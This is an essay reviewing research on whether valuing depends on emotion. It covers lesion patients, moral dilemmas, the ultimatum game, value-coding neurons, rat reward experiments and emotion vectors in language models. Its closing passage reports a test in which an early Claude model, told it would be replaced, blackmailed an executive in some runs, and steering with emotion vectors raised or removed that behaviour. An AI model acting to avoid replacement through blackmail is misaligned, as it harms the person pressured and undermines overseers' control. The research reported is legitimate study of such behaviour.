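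Kahane and Shackel also asked why a loss of emotion would change only the answers about high-conflict actions, when healthy people rated low-conflict and high-conflict actions as equally emotional. Koenigs and colleagues replied that a learned rule is enough to settle the low-conflict cases, whatever a person feels. This is reasonable, but they had not measured the patients' emotions during the task.

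The wording of the questions is another weakness. Participants said what they would do, and a person might say she would push the man even if she thought it was wrong. The patients were also less prone to embarrassment, so they may have been more willing to admit to a shocking choice.

### Failed attempts to harm

In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) avoided this weakness by asking people to rate somebody else's action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). They tested nine patients with vmPFC damage, five of whom had taken part in the 2007 experiment, along with seven people with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people.

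The 24 stories had everyday settings and came in four versions. Suppose, for example, that a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee. She may believe that it is sugar or that it is poison, and she may be right or wrong. The patients' judgements differed from those of the other groups in only one version:

| What she believes | What happens | Patients' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| The powder is sugar | No harm | Normal |
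| The powder is sugar | The friend is poisoned | Normal |
| The powder is poison | No harm | More lenient than normal |
| The powder is poison | The friend is poisoned | Normal |

All nine patients judged failed attempts to cause harm more permissible than accidents that did cause harm. The comparison groups tended to judge the accidents more permissible, though not significantly. The patients judged a failed attempt more harshly than an innocent action with the same harmless result, so they did understand what the characters intended, but they gave that intention too little weight.

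Young and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the aversion people normally feel towards someone who means harm. On this view, the damage weakens emotional responses to things a person only infers or imagines, such as intentions, but an actual death can still affect a patient. The explanation fits the missing responses before risky cards in the Iowa Gambling Task. But Young and colleagues did not measure emotion during the moral judgement task either, and the damage could have reduced the weight of intentions in some other way.

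### Bodily responses during moral decisions

Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010) measured skin conductance during moral judgement in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*. Healthy people showed skin conductance responses before they approved of personal moral violations, and those with stronger responses gave fewer utilitarian answers. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage showed no such responses and approved of more violations.

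Damasio's hypothesis predicts these results, but they have the same weakness as the card game results, because the damage could have changed the judgements and the sweating separately. The healthy people also sweated before approving of the violation, so the response was evidently not enough to stop them from approving.

Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining detailed scenes, has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage chose the utilitarian option less often than the comparison group and more often gave the "deontological" response, rejecting actions that harm even one person. They also had stronger skin conductance responses. This is a problem for Gerrans's idea that patients with vmPFC damage mainly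 have trouble imagining events. If failing to picture the victim made people more willing to approve of harm, hippocampal damage should have made them more willing too.

Cui and Nakano (2024), in *Interoceptive Brain Processing Influences Moral Decision Making*, looked for a bodily influence on moral choices in healthy people. They gave 36 dilemmas to 27 students in Osaka while recording their heartbeats and their brains' electrical activity. They averaged the brain activity that followed each heartbeat to estimate how strongly the brain was responding to the heart. This response was larger when students refused the harmful action than when they accepted it, both while they read the dilemma and while they decided. Heart rate did not differ, so a faster pulse cannot explain the result.

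Cui and Nakano claim an influence in their title, but they accept that they found only a correlation. A dilemma that horrifies people might both make them refuse and increase the brain's response to the heart, without that response causing the refusal. They had also expected a larger response to personal dilemmas than to impersonal ones, but found no difference. The effect appeared over different parts of the scalp during reading and deciding, and its size in one phase did not predict its size in the other, so it may not have been a single signal. When they analysed only the 20 students who had used all four answer options, the difference during the decision was no longer significant. The students also took about two seconds longer to decide when they refused the harmful action, which does not suggest a quick gut reaction.

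### Unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, which Srivastava and colleagues used to study the effects of anger, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other can accept the offer, or reject it and leave both with nothing. People who reject a low offer give up money, apparently because they resent the unfairness. If patients with vmPFC damage are simply less emotional, they should feel little resentment and accept low offers.

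Koenigs and Tranel (2007), in *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, had patients play the ultimatum game with 22 proposers, who each offered a share of $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did. A general loss of emotion cannot explain both experiments, because it should increase approval of pushing a man off a bridge but reduce rejections of unfair offers. *The role of social cognition in decision making* comes to the same conclusion, and also notes that players in the ultimatum game won or lost real money, whereas answers to the dilemmas had no consequences for anyone.

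Koenigs and colleagues proposed that the damage weakens guilt and compassion, which matter in the dilemmas, but also makes people worse at controlling anger when provoked. Patients with this damage can be both cold and short-tempered, and Elliot had brief outbursts. The proposal implies that the patients were unusually angry about the low offers.

Moretti, Dragone and di Pellegrino (2009), in *Reward and Social Valuation Deficits Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage*, tested this with seven patients with vmPFC damage, six people with damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. Everyone played three versions of the game, each with 18 offers of a share of €10. In the ordinary version, the offer appeared on a screen and the player received the money later. In the second, the proposer also handed over an envelope of cash, which the player could keep by accepting. In the third, the player knew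 that a computer generated the offers at random.

The patients again rejected more low offers than the other groups in the ordinary version. With the cash in front of them, their estimated probability of accepting rose by 54 percentage points and they no longer differed significantly from the others, although the offers were just as unfair. The patients rated their anger about the same as healthy people did. In a separate session with five of the patients, skin conductance did not rise more after unfair offers than after fair ones, although it did in healthy people. The ratings came after each game, so they could have missed a brief flash of anger, but together these results make uncontrolled anger an unlikely explanation for the patients' rejections.

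Moretti and colleagues think the patients rejected the offers because money they could not see and would only receive later had little appeal for them. The experiment can't show whether visibility or immediacy made the difference, because the envelope provided both.

### Can one explanation cover both results?

This explanation is hard to apply to the dilemmas. The patients cannot see the five people on the track, just as they could not see the promised euros, so if absent benefits have little appeal for them, saving five lives should have had little appeal too. But the victim is also absent, so the patients may have felt little for either side and decided by counting lives. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, similarly proposes that the patients neglect whatever is not part of their present experience,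 including other people's intentions. This could explain all the findings, but only because a defender can decide, after seeing the results, which parts of a written story count as present.

It may be better to assume two separate changes. Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, analysed the choices of six patients with a model that treats guilt and envy separately. In a standard model of this kind, the value of a division of money is

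own share − envy × (other's share − own share)

when the other person gets more. When the player gets more, the model instead subtracts guilt multiplied by the player's advantage. An offer of €2 out of €10 is worth 2 − 6 × envy, so a player whose envy is above one third will reject it. Krajbich and colleagues concluded that the patients' sense of guilt was weaker than normal.

Weaker guilt could explain the answers to the dilemmas, but it has no effect on offers that leave the player worse off. If money promised for later has only half its usual value to a patient, however, the same offer is worth 1 − 6 × envy, and he will reject it if his envy is above one sixth. He would reject more offers than a healthy person without being more envious or angry, and the cash in the envelope would restore the normal threshold. This combination of weaker guilt and less value placed on later money is speculative,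 but it explains the main results better than a single loss of emotion does. Neither change has to involve the body, since both could be changes in how the brain assigns value.

Healthy people accepted more low offers from the computer than from human players, presumably because there was nobody to punish. The patients rejected the computer's offers about as often as the human ones, although they too reported less anger at the computer. Something other than envy of a particular person must have contributed to the patients' rejections.

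### Moral judgement without motivation

Philosophers became interested in these patients because of a dispute over motive internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must be at least a little motivated to do it. Hare held a strong version. Joseph is a problem for Hare but not for weaker versions, because he may have had some motivation to take the better option and a stronger desire for the worse one. A counterexample to the weaker versions would have to be someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something and has no motivation at all to do it.

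Roskies argues that patients with vmPFC damage are such people. Her argument has two main premises:

- The patients sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things.
- On at least some of these occasions, they have no motivation to do them.

Roskies argues that patients with prefrontal damage make real moral judgements but are not motivated by them, so moral judgement does not require motivation. She counts their judgements as real because they learned moral language before their injuries, still use it correctly and still reason normally about moral questions. She infers that they are not motivated from their conduct and their weak skin conductance responses. An internalist, who holds that moral judgement does require motivation, could reply that this applies only to rational people, and that these patients are not rational in the relevant way. Roskies objects that if being rational just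 means being moved by one's judgements, this version of internalism is true but trivial.

Cholbi disputes the first premise. We normally judge what people believe by what they do and feel as well as what they say, and by that standard it is doubtful that the patients believe what they say about right and wrong. The suggestion that they answer the dilemmas by applying learned rules gives him some support, because a person can apply a rule without accepting it, as an atheist can say what a religion forbids. But in the high-conflict dilemmas two rules conflicted, and the patients had to decide which took priority. Their judgements are sometimes unusual, but this does not show that they lack moral beliefs.

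The philosopher Jeanette Kennett and the psychologist Cordelia Fine question both premises. They argue that internalism concerns the judgements people make about themselves in an actual situation, such as "I ought to go home now", whereas the evidence comes mostly from interviews about imaginary cases. A patient might answer such questions well but fail to judge, in a real situation, that he ought to do anything. Koenigs and colleagues did ask participants what they themselves would do about the runaway wagon, but that situation was imaginary too. Kennett and Fine also think that the patients have trouble with decisions in general, so their bad conduct is poor evidence that they lack moral motivation in particular. Elliot, for example, lost his own savings, and wanting to keep those requires no moral principle.

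The second premise is weaker. Sweating at photographs is a poor measure of whether someone is motivated to act, and patients with prefrontal damage responded normally when they described the pictures aloud. Lockwood's patients did less for a stranger than healthy people did, but they still did a good deal. Even a weak motive would satisfy the weaker versions of internalism. A better test would use a task like Lockwood's, ask patients on each turn whether they ought to help, and record whether they made any effort after saying yes.

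### What the dispute means for the constitutive claim

Internalism is about motivation, while the constitutive claim is about affect. The two claims are similar if affect is understood functionally, because any internal good-or-bad state that moves a person to act then counts as affect. They differ more if affect has to be conscious, since a person might be motivated without feeling anything.

If Roskies is right, a person can judge something good without any affect towards it, at least on the functional reading. This would refute the constitutive claim for anyone who thinks, like Michael Smith, that valuing something is essentially judging it good. It would not count against Scheffler's account, on which believing that something is worthwhile is only one of four conditions for valuing it. The patients would still believe that certain things are worthwhile, but they would no longer value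 them in Scheffler's fuller sense.

If Cholbi is right, the patients have lost the judgement along with the motivation, so they are not a counterexample even to the claim about judgement. They would support that claim only if there were evidence, apart from the missing motivation, that they had lost the beliefs. If Kennett and Fine are right, the patients do not yet test the claim, because nobody has established what they judge in real situations or whether those judgements motivate them.

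Damasio does not seem to hold the constitutive claim about moral judgement. He told Science News, in *Feeling Right from Wrong*, that people can judge moral dilemmas by reason alone, emotion alone or a mixture of the two. But the patients in the 2007 experiment had lost only part of their affect, so their answers can't show that reason alone is enough.

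## Value signals and pleasure in brain recordings and animal experiments

Patients with vmPFC damage may have lost bodily signals, learned values or both, and researchers can rarely tell which from the patients' choices. Recordings from healthy brains let researchers compare a region's activity with what an animal or person chooses, and some of this activity tracks how good an option is. If that activity is itself affect, valuing involves affect even when someone picks one yoghurt over another without feeling anything in particular. If it isn't, affect might still matter at another point, for example when the brain learns what things are worth.

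### Neurons that track the value of juice

Researchers can't measure value directly, as they can measure the volume of a drink, so they infer it from trade-offs. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) gives the example of a customer who finds one scoop of chocolate ice cream exactly as attractive as two scoops of vanilla.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, applied the same method to monkeys choosing between different amounts of two juices. In one case, a monkey's choices implied that one unit of its preferred juice was worth 4.1 units of the other. Three units of the other juice were therefore worth 3 ÷ 4.1 = 0.73 units of the preferred one, so the monkey should usually have chosen one unit of the preferred juice over them. Six units were worth 6 ÷ 4.1 = 1.46, so it should usually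 have chosen the six units over one unit of the preferred juice.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded 931 cells in the orbitofrontal cortex and found three kinds whose activity matched the monkeys' choices between juices. "Offer value" cells tracked the value of one of the juices offered, "chosen value" cells tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and "taste" cells indicated which juice it chose. If a monkey values one unit of its preferred juice as much as four of the other, a chosen value cell should respond about equally to both. The cells' activity did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes to choose it.

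A later experiment found that a cell tracking the value of apple juice did so whether the alternative was grape juice or water. Choices based on such a signal can't be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because each option keeps the same value whatever the alternative is. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also describe an experiment in which male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females. Orbitofrontal cells tracked the values implied by this trade-off too, so the signal isn't limited to food and drink.

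These findings are correlations, but there is also evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps produce the choice. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, researchers passed a weak electric current through this region while monkeys chose between juices. The current disrupted the comparison of the offers without changing the value of either one.

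### Value in human brain scans

Most human evidence comes from functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 such studies, which had 3,857 participants in total. They treated one outcome as more valuable than another if people would choose it over the other. They looked for places in the brain where many studies had found that activity rose or fell with value.

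Of the 200 studies that found activity rising with value anywhere in the brain, 56% found it in the vmPFC and about 73% in the striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. Activity that rose as value fell was much rarer in both regions. The vmPFC and the lower front part of the striatum responded to value both when people were choosing and when they received something. Both areas responded to money and to other rewards such as drinks, smells, music and attractive faces.

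By contrast, activity in the front part of the insula tended to rise with both larger rewards and larger penalties, which Bartra and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of arousal or of how much an outcome stands out. Skin conductance also doesn't show whether an outcome is good or bad. The insula finding is awkward for Damasio's account, because a somatic marker represented there would have to make that distinction. The finding isn't decisive, since it comes from comparing different studies, and a scan averages over many cells, some of which might distinguish good from bad.

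*Economic value in the Brain* is a narrower analysis of 24 studies in which 731 people bid for goods in an auction designed to reveal what each item was worth to them. Higher bidding was associated with more activity in the striatum on both sides of the brain and in parts of the outer surface of the right frontal lobe. So the striatum seems to track value under several definitions, though the other regions linked to value depend partly on the task.

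### Why a value signal need not be a feeling

Monkeys cannot report whether they enjoy juice. People can, but Bartra and colleagues sorted outcomes by preference and did not require studies to ask participants how they felt. The phrase "subjective value" can make this easy to miss. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* explains that economists use it for what an individual chooses, which is different from how pleasant something consciously seems.

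People usually enjoy what they prefer, so a brain region that tracked only enjoyment would look much like one that tracked only value. To distinguish them, researchers need cases in which value and enjoyment differ. The timing of the response helps a little, because the vmPFC tracks value while people are still deciding, before they could enjoy the outcome, though they might already enjoy looking forward to it.

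Some of the value signal in human brain scans might also reflect the brain preparing the body for a reward, or sensing that preparation. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai warn that value-related activity in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex may be hard to separate from activity related to autonomic responses. Human scans often show value signals there, whereas recordings from single neurons in monkeys come mainly from further out.

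Orbitofrontal cells adjust to the range of values on offer, so the same rate of firing can stand for a small reward when all the rewards are small and for a large one when they are all large. If firing were pleasure, the best of several tiny drinks would be as pleasant as the best of several large ones. This is not a strong objection to treating these signals as feelings, since people's pleasure also depends on what they are used to.

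If affect is understood functionally, the value signal is affect almost by definition, and Rolls does treat the brain's signal of expected value as an emotional state. The recordings don't settle whether the signal is affect if the term means a conscious feeling or a bodily state.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has separated the motivation to pursue a reward from the pleasure it gives. He calls them "wanting" and "liking", usually in quotation marks because he means brain processes that need not be conscious. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009) treat learning about rewards as a third process that can also be separated from the other two.

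How much a rat eats is a poor measure of liking, because a rat has to want food before it will go and get it. Researchers therefore put a small amount of liquid straight into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, film its reaction and score the film in slow motion. After sugar water, rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws. After something disgusting, they gape, shake their heads and flail their forelimbs.

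Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, proposed that dopamine makes rewards and the cues for them attractive. After reviewing the evidence and testing rats whose dopamine they had depleted, they concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward, as scientists had long thought, or for learning what predicts it. Raising dopamine should therefore increase wanting without increasing liking. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* applies this idea to amphetamine, which stimulates dopamine and can make a cue for sugar more attractive.

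Liking depends on smaller and more fragile brain systems than wanting does. One of them is in the nucleus accumbens, where opium-like chemicals can make a sweet taste more pleasant. Wanting also involves the nucleus accumbens, so when a brain scan shows activity in this part of the striatum, we can't tell whether the person wants the reward, likes it or both.

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson argue that addiction is mainly an excess of wanting. A person may crave a drug intensely without enjoying it any more than before. On their view, the strength of the craving that makes a smoker light another cigarette against her own judgement doesn't show how much pleasure she gets from it.

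If wanting can guide choice without liking, then valuing in the thin sense doesn't always depend on pleasure. It could still depend on affect under the functional reading, since wanting is an internal state that moves an animal towards something. It could also depend on a conscious feeling other than pleasure, because a craving can be very unpleasant. The rat experiments can't settle this, because a paw lick is a movement from which researchers can only infer that the rat feels pleasure.

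### Thirsty people and unseen faces

Some of the evidence for unfelt affect in humans comes from a 2005 experiment by Winkielman and colleagues. Showing thirsty people happy or angry faces very briefly changed how much they drank but not how they said they felt.

This detail fits the psychologist Frederick Toates's suggestion in the 1980s that cues for a reward become more attractive when the body needs the reward. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes this idea as an extension of alliesthesia, the fact that food tastes better to a hungry person and coolness feels better to a hot one. An unseen smile might similarly increase a thirsty person's attraction to a drink, but have little attraction to increase in someone who is not thirsty. A general improvement in mood would be more likely to affect everybody.

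People also rated the drink more highly after happy faces, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate wanting from liking. Everyone in it also had some conscious affect. Thirst is a bodily feeling, and the faces may only have changed how strongly it influenced people. We therefore can't conclude from the experiment whether someone with no conscious affect at all would value a drink.

### Learning by tasting

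The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine produced what may be the best animal evidence that values depend on affect, in experiments on what they call incentive learning. A rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets when it isn't very hungry. The researchers then make it hungry and return it to the lever, but deliver no pellets, so that it can't learn anything new from the results. Hunger makes the rat press more only if it has already eaten the pellets while hungry.

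Likewise, a rat that learned to press for pellets while hungry goes on pressing after a large meal, unless it has already eaten them while full. It needs that experience to learn that the pellets are worth less when it is full.

Salt gives similar results. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, describe earlier experiments in which salt-deficient rats did not perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it while deficient.

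Dickinson and Balleine propose that pleasure connects the body's needs with the animal's knowledge of what its actions bring. A hungry rat tastes a pellet, likes it more than before, and stores the higher value. Later it uses the stored value to decide whether pressing is worthwhile. On this account, affect sets the value before the choice, so the rat need not feel anything as it presses.

On this account, an animal that had never experienced good or bad tastes couldn't learn which foods to work for, but one that lost the capacity for pleasure could keep using its stored values until its needs changed. The patients whose brains were damaged in infancy seemed to differ from Elliot in a similar way, since he could still state values that they may never have learned.

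But tasting gives a rat information as well as pleasure. The rat might learn that the pellets are good to eat in this state, and feel pleasure only as a side effect. Blunting the pleasure while leaving the taste intact would show which matters. Finding a food less pleasant also doesn't always change choice. After eating a lot of a food, patients with vmPFC damage rated it as less pleasant but kept choosing the action that brought it.

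People also have other ways of learning what things are worth. A patient with low sodium whose doctor tells her to eat something salty can buy crisps without tasting one first. She may need past experience of feeling better or worse to care about the advice, but she doesn't need to have eaten crisps while low on sodium.

### Rats that sought a salt they had never liked

Robinson and Berridge's own experiment is hard to explain if animals in a new state always have to taste a reward before they pursue it. They taught 12 rats that when a certain lever came out of the wall with a sound, a liquid about three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths. The rats reacted to the liquid with disgust. They soon learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever predicted sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third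 lever predicted nothing.

After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats injections that made their brains respond as if their bodies were badly short of sodium. None of the rats had ever been in this state. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid, so the rats could not find out that salt would now taste good.

The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, even though pressing had never brought them anything. They paid no more attention than before to the sugar lever or the lever that predicted nothing, so they were not just more excitable.

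When the researchers later gave the rats the salty liquid, they stuck out their tongues and licked their paws about 40 times as much as they ever had for salt before. But tasting it didn't make the lever more attractive. The lever lost much of its attraction a few days later, once the rats' sodium was back to normal.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula that combines what the rat has learned with the state it is in. If we leave out rewards further in the future, it is

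value of cue now = learned value + log κ,

where κ (kappa) reflects the rat's present state. In the state in which the rat did its learning, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stays the same. Suppose the learned value of the salt lever is −2 and sodium loss raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the lever's value becomes −2 + 3 = 1, and the rat approaches what it used to avoid.

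The formula describes the reversal, but it doesn't explain why the same rise in κ didn't also raise the sugar lever's value. Robinson and Berridge explain this by the rat's memory of what each lever predicts. The rat remembers that the salt lever predicts a salty taste, separately from how unpleasant that taste was, and its present state gives saltiness a new value, so κ has to be specific to salt.

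### Did the rats need affect to want the lever?

Salt this strong had always disgusted the rats, so a record of their good and bad experiences would have marked the lever as bad. The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that a cue can become attractive only through a history of pleasant results. It is also a problem for somatic markers as a general account of value, because Damasio's markers come from past experience.

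But the rats did show affect. Over 80% of them began to stick out their tongues or lick their paws toward the end of the time the lever was present, before they had tasted any salt in their new state. The thought of salt, if rats have such thoughts, may already have been pleasant. Since the rats approached the lever as soon as it appeared, the wanting may have come before the liking. But they might also have liked the cue from the start without making a visible movement.

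The body was clearly involved, too. A sodium shortage raises the levels of certain hormones that act on the brain, and the injections imitated this. On the bodily reading, the lever's new value depended on affect if we count the signals of sodium hunger as affect. These signals differ from a racing heart or a tight stomach, and they would probably survive in most people with pure autonomic failure or a spinal cord injury.

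Robinson and Berridge looked for the brain regions responsible in a separate group of 21 rats by measuring a protein that cells produce after they have been active. The combination of the salt lever and sodium loss greatly increased activity in the nucleus accumbens, especially in the part associated with liking. Activity also seemed to rise in the orbitofrontal cortex, but the increase was not statistically significant.

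Dopamine may matter less for salt appetite than Berridge's theory would suggest. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, switching off the nucleus accumbens reduced rats' motivation for salt, but blocking the dopamine receptors there did not affect their appetite for it. Dopamine cells elsewhere in the brain did respond differently to salt when the rats were short of it. The experiment measured the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine might still be needed for a cue to attract the rats.

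### Being drawn to a cue and acting for a goal

Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to taste a food before its value changed, while Robinson and Berridge's rats did not. Robinson and Berridge suggest that this is because the tasks differed. In their experiment, the lever was a cue. The salt had arrived whether or not the rat touched the lever, so a rat that nibbled the lever was drawn to the cue and was not trying to get anything. In the experiments on incentive learning, the rats pressed a lever to get food and had to judge whether the food was worth the effort.

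Someone who is not planning to eat may pass a bakery, smell bread and suddenly want some. The smell can act on her present hunger at once. When the same person decides in the morning whether the bakery is worth a detour, she has to recall what its bread is worth to her, and she may rely on how much she enjoyed it before.

This distinction explains most of the results, though it isn't always clear-cut. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment from the 1960s in which a shortage of sodium made rats press more on a lever that had previously brought them salt. They point out that such a lever is both a cue and a means of getting salt. If a rat is drawn to the lever and bumps it, the experimenter will record a press, whatever the rat is trying to do. A rod that the rat can push left for salt or right for sugar would be a better test, because the rod would attract the rat equally whichever way the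 rat pushed.

If the distinction is right, the dependence claim may be true of one kind of valuing but not another. Animals may need to have liked a food in a given bodily state before they will plan to get it in that state, but a cue for the food may attract them without that experience. Nina's choice of flatmate is more like planning, since nothing about an applicant satisfies a bodily need and she has to consider what living with him would be like. Damasio also cares most about this kind of choice. But we can't safely apply the rat results directly to Nina, because she can reason about a future she has never experienced.

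### Happiness that follows reward

In incentive learning, liking comes before value. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, found a case in which feeling seems to come after value. They repeatedly asked people how happy they were while they made choices with uncertain rewards. Happiness depended on recent expectations and on whether results had been better or worse than expected, not on how much a person had earned so far.

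*Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* gives the model as

happiness = w₀ + w₁ × CR + w₂ × EV + w₃ × RPE.

CR stands for rewards from safe choices, EV for the average return of the gambles the person chose, and RPE for the prediction error, a gamble's result minus its average return. Each is a running total in which older events count for less. The baseline w₀ and the other weights differ from person to person.

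Suppose a player takes a gamble with an equal chance of winning £2 or nothing, so EV is £1. If w₂ is 0.4 and w₃ is 0.6, winning £2 adds 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 to her happiness, and winning nothing changes it by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2. If her chance of winning had been 90%, EV would have been £1.80, and the same £2 would have added 0.4 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84. Whenever w₃ is larger than w₂, a reward brings less happiness the more a person expected it.

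The model also fitted the answers of 18,420 people who played a smartphone game. Rutledge Lab's *An equation to predict happiness* reports that activity in the striatum during the task could predict changes in happiness. A preregistered replication, *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), mostly confirmed the results.

A later study, *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, suggests that the amount of a reward may matter less than this model implies. It compared several models of happiness in a task in which players had to learn which option was more likely to win. A model based on how likely a win had seemed, and how surprising the result was, explained 58% of the variation in happiness when the chances stayed the same and 62% when they changed. A similar model that also included the size of the reward explained only 43% and 48%. However,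 a model based on recent wins and losses alone did about as well as the best one, so these figures don't show that happiness depended specifically on learning.

### Which comes first?

In Rutledge and colleagues' model, a player must already have an expectation before a result can change her happiness. The expectation is a kind of valuation, and the model calculates happiness from it. In the equation, happiness doesn't affect what she expects or chooses next. If the brain works this way, she can tell from her happiness how well things are going, but her happiness isn't what made the gamble valuable to her.

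The model doesn't establish that, because Rutledge and colleagues set out to explain happiness, not choice. A player who is pleased with a win may value the next gamble more highly, and a model of happiness alone would not reveal this. They also asked about general happiness rather than the pleasure of a particular taste or win. Researchers could test whether happiness affects value by changing people's mood without changing their rewards, then checking whether their estimates of the next gamble or their willingness to take it changed.

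Feeling and valuation may commonly occur in either order. A hungry rat likes a pellet and stores a higher value for it, and that value determines what the rat expects from the next one. If the next pellet is stale, the rat's disappointment, or whatever state in a rat corresponds to it, depends on the earlier valuation and may lower the value again.

On one philosophical view, to like something is already to experience it as good, so it is partly a mistake to ask whether pleasure causes a valuation or results from one. A rat's pleasure in salt would itself be a valuation. This view supports a limited version of the constitutive claim, that affect is part of one way of valuing. It doesn't support the general version, because an orbitofrontal cell can track the value of a juice before the monkey has drunk it, and a cue can attract an animal more strongly without the reward becoming any more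 pleasant.

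## Emotion-like states and choice in AI language models

A rat short of sodium values salt because its body needs it, but a language model has no bodily needs. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. Such a system could plausibly represent what is good or bad without anything like affect. Researchers have begun to test this, first by checking whether models have consistent preferences and then by looking for emotion-like activity that influences what they choose.

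### How consistent models' preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then tested whether a single set of values could explain the choices. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. The probability of choosing A over B is then

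P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ uses the bell curve to turn a difference into a probability. If A's average utility is 1 higher than B's and σ² is 0.5 for both, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and larger models also made fewer circular choices.

Choices about money can be orderly too. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. Five took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Others did worse, including GPT-4o-mini, which took the gamble in more than half the cases where it was worth less.

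The more capable models therefore value things in the thin sense, at least when a researcher describes the options for them. Their orderly choices are not evidence of affect, since nematode worms also choose food in an orderly way.

### How a concept can be a direction

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which the network's layers update one after another. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space, and the further the point lies in a concept's direction, the more strongly the model is representing that concept.

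Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model, averaged its activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. After also removing patterns that were common in unemotional text, they had an emotion vector for each emotion.

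Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) for stories about desperate people and (1, 1) for all the stories. The "desperate" vector would be

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

Researchers can measure how far the model's activity extends along this vector at any point in a conversation, much as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded cells while monkeys chose juice. They can also add some of the vector to the activity, which is called steering. Adding a quarter of it to (1, 4) gives (1.5, 4), and the model computes the rest of its answer from the changed numbers. Measuring shows only a correlation, but if steering changes the answer, the added activity caused the change.

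The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When researchers varied only the dose of painkiller a user claimed to have taken, activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous.

### What emotion vectors change in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested preferences. They paired each of 64 activities with every other in both orders and recorded which of the two the model favoured. From the results they calculated an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that more strongly activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of .71), and those that more strongly activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−.74).

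They then steered the model while it processed half of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised these activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously evenly matched with another would now win about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Of the 35 emotion vectors they tried, those most closely associated with preference also changed it most.

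This shows that internal activity associated with an emotion can change a model's ranking. But the researchers added the vector only where the model was processing the description of an activity, so the vector may have made that activity seem more pleasant or hostile without changing any general state of the model. That would be closer to evaluative valence, finding something good or bad, than to being in a good or bad state. The added vectors were also very strong, about half the size of the model's typical internal activity.

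In two other experiments, the researchers steered the model throughout a task, at much lower strengths. In one, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and learned from the company's emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the model's typical activity raised this to 72%, and subtracting it reduced the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector eliminated the blackmail, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

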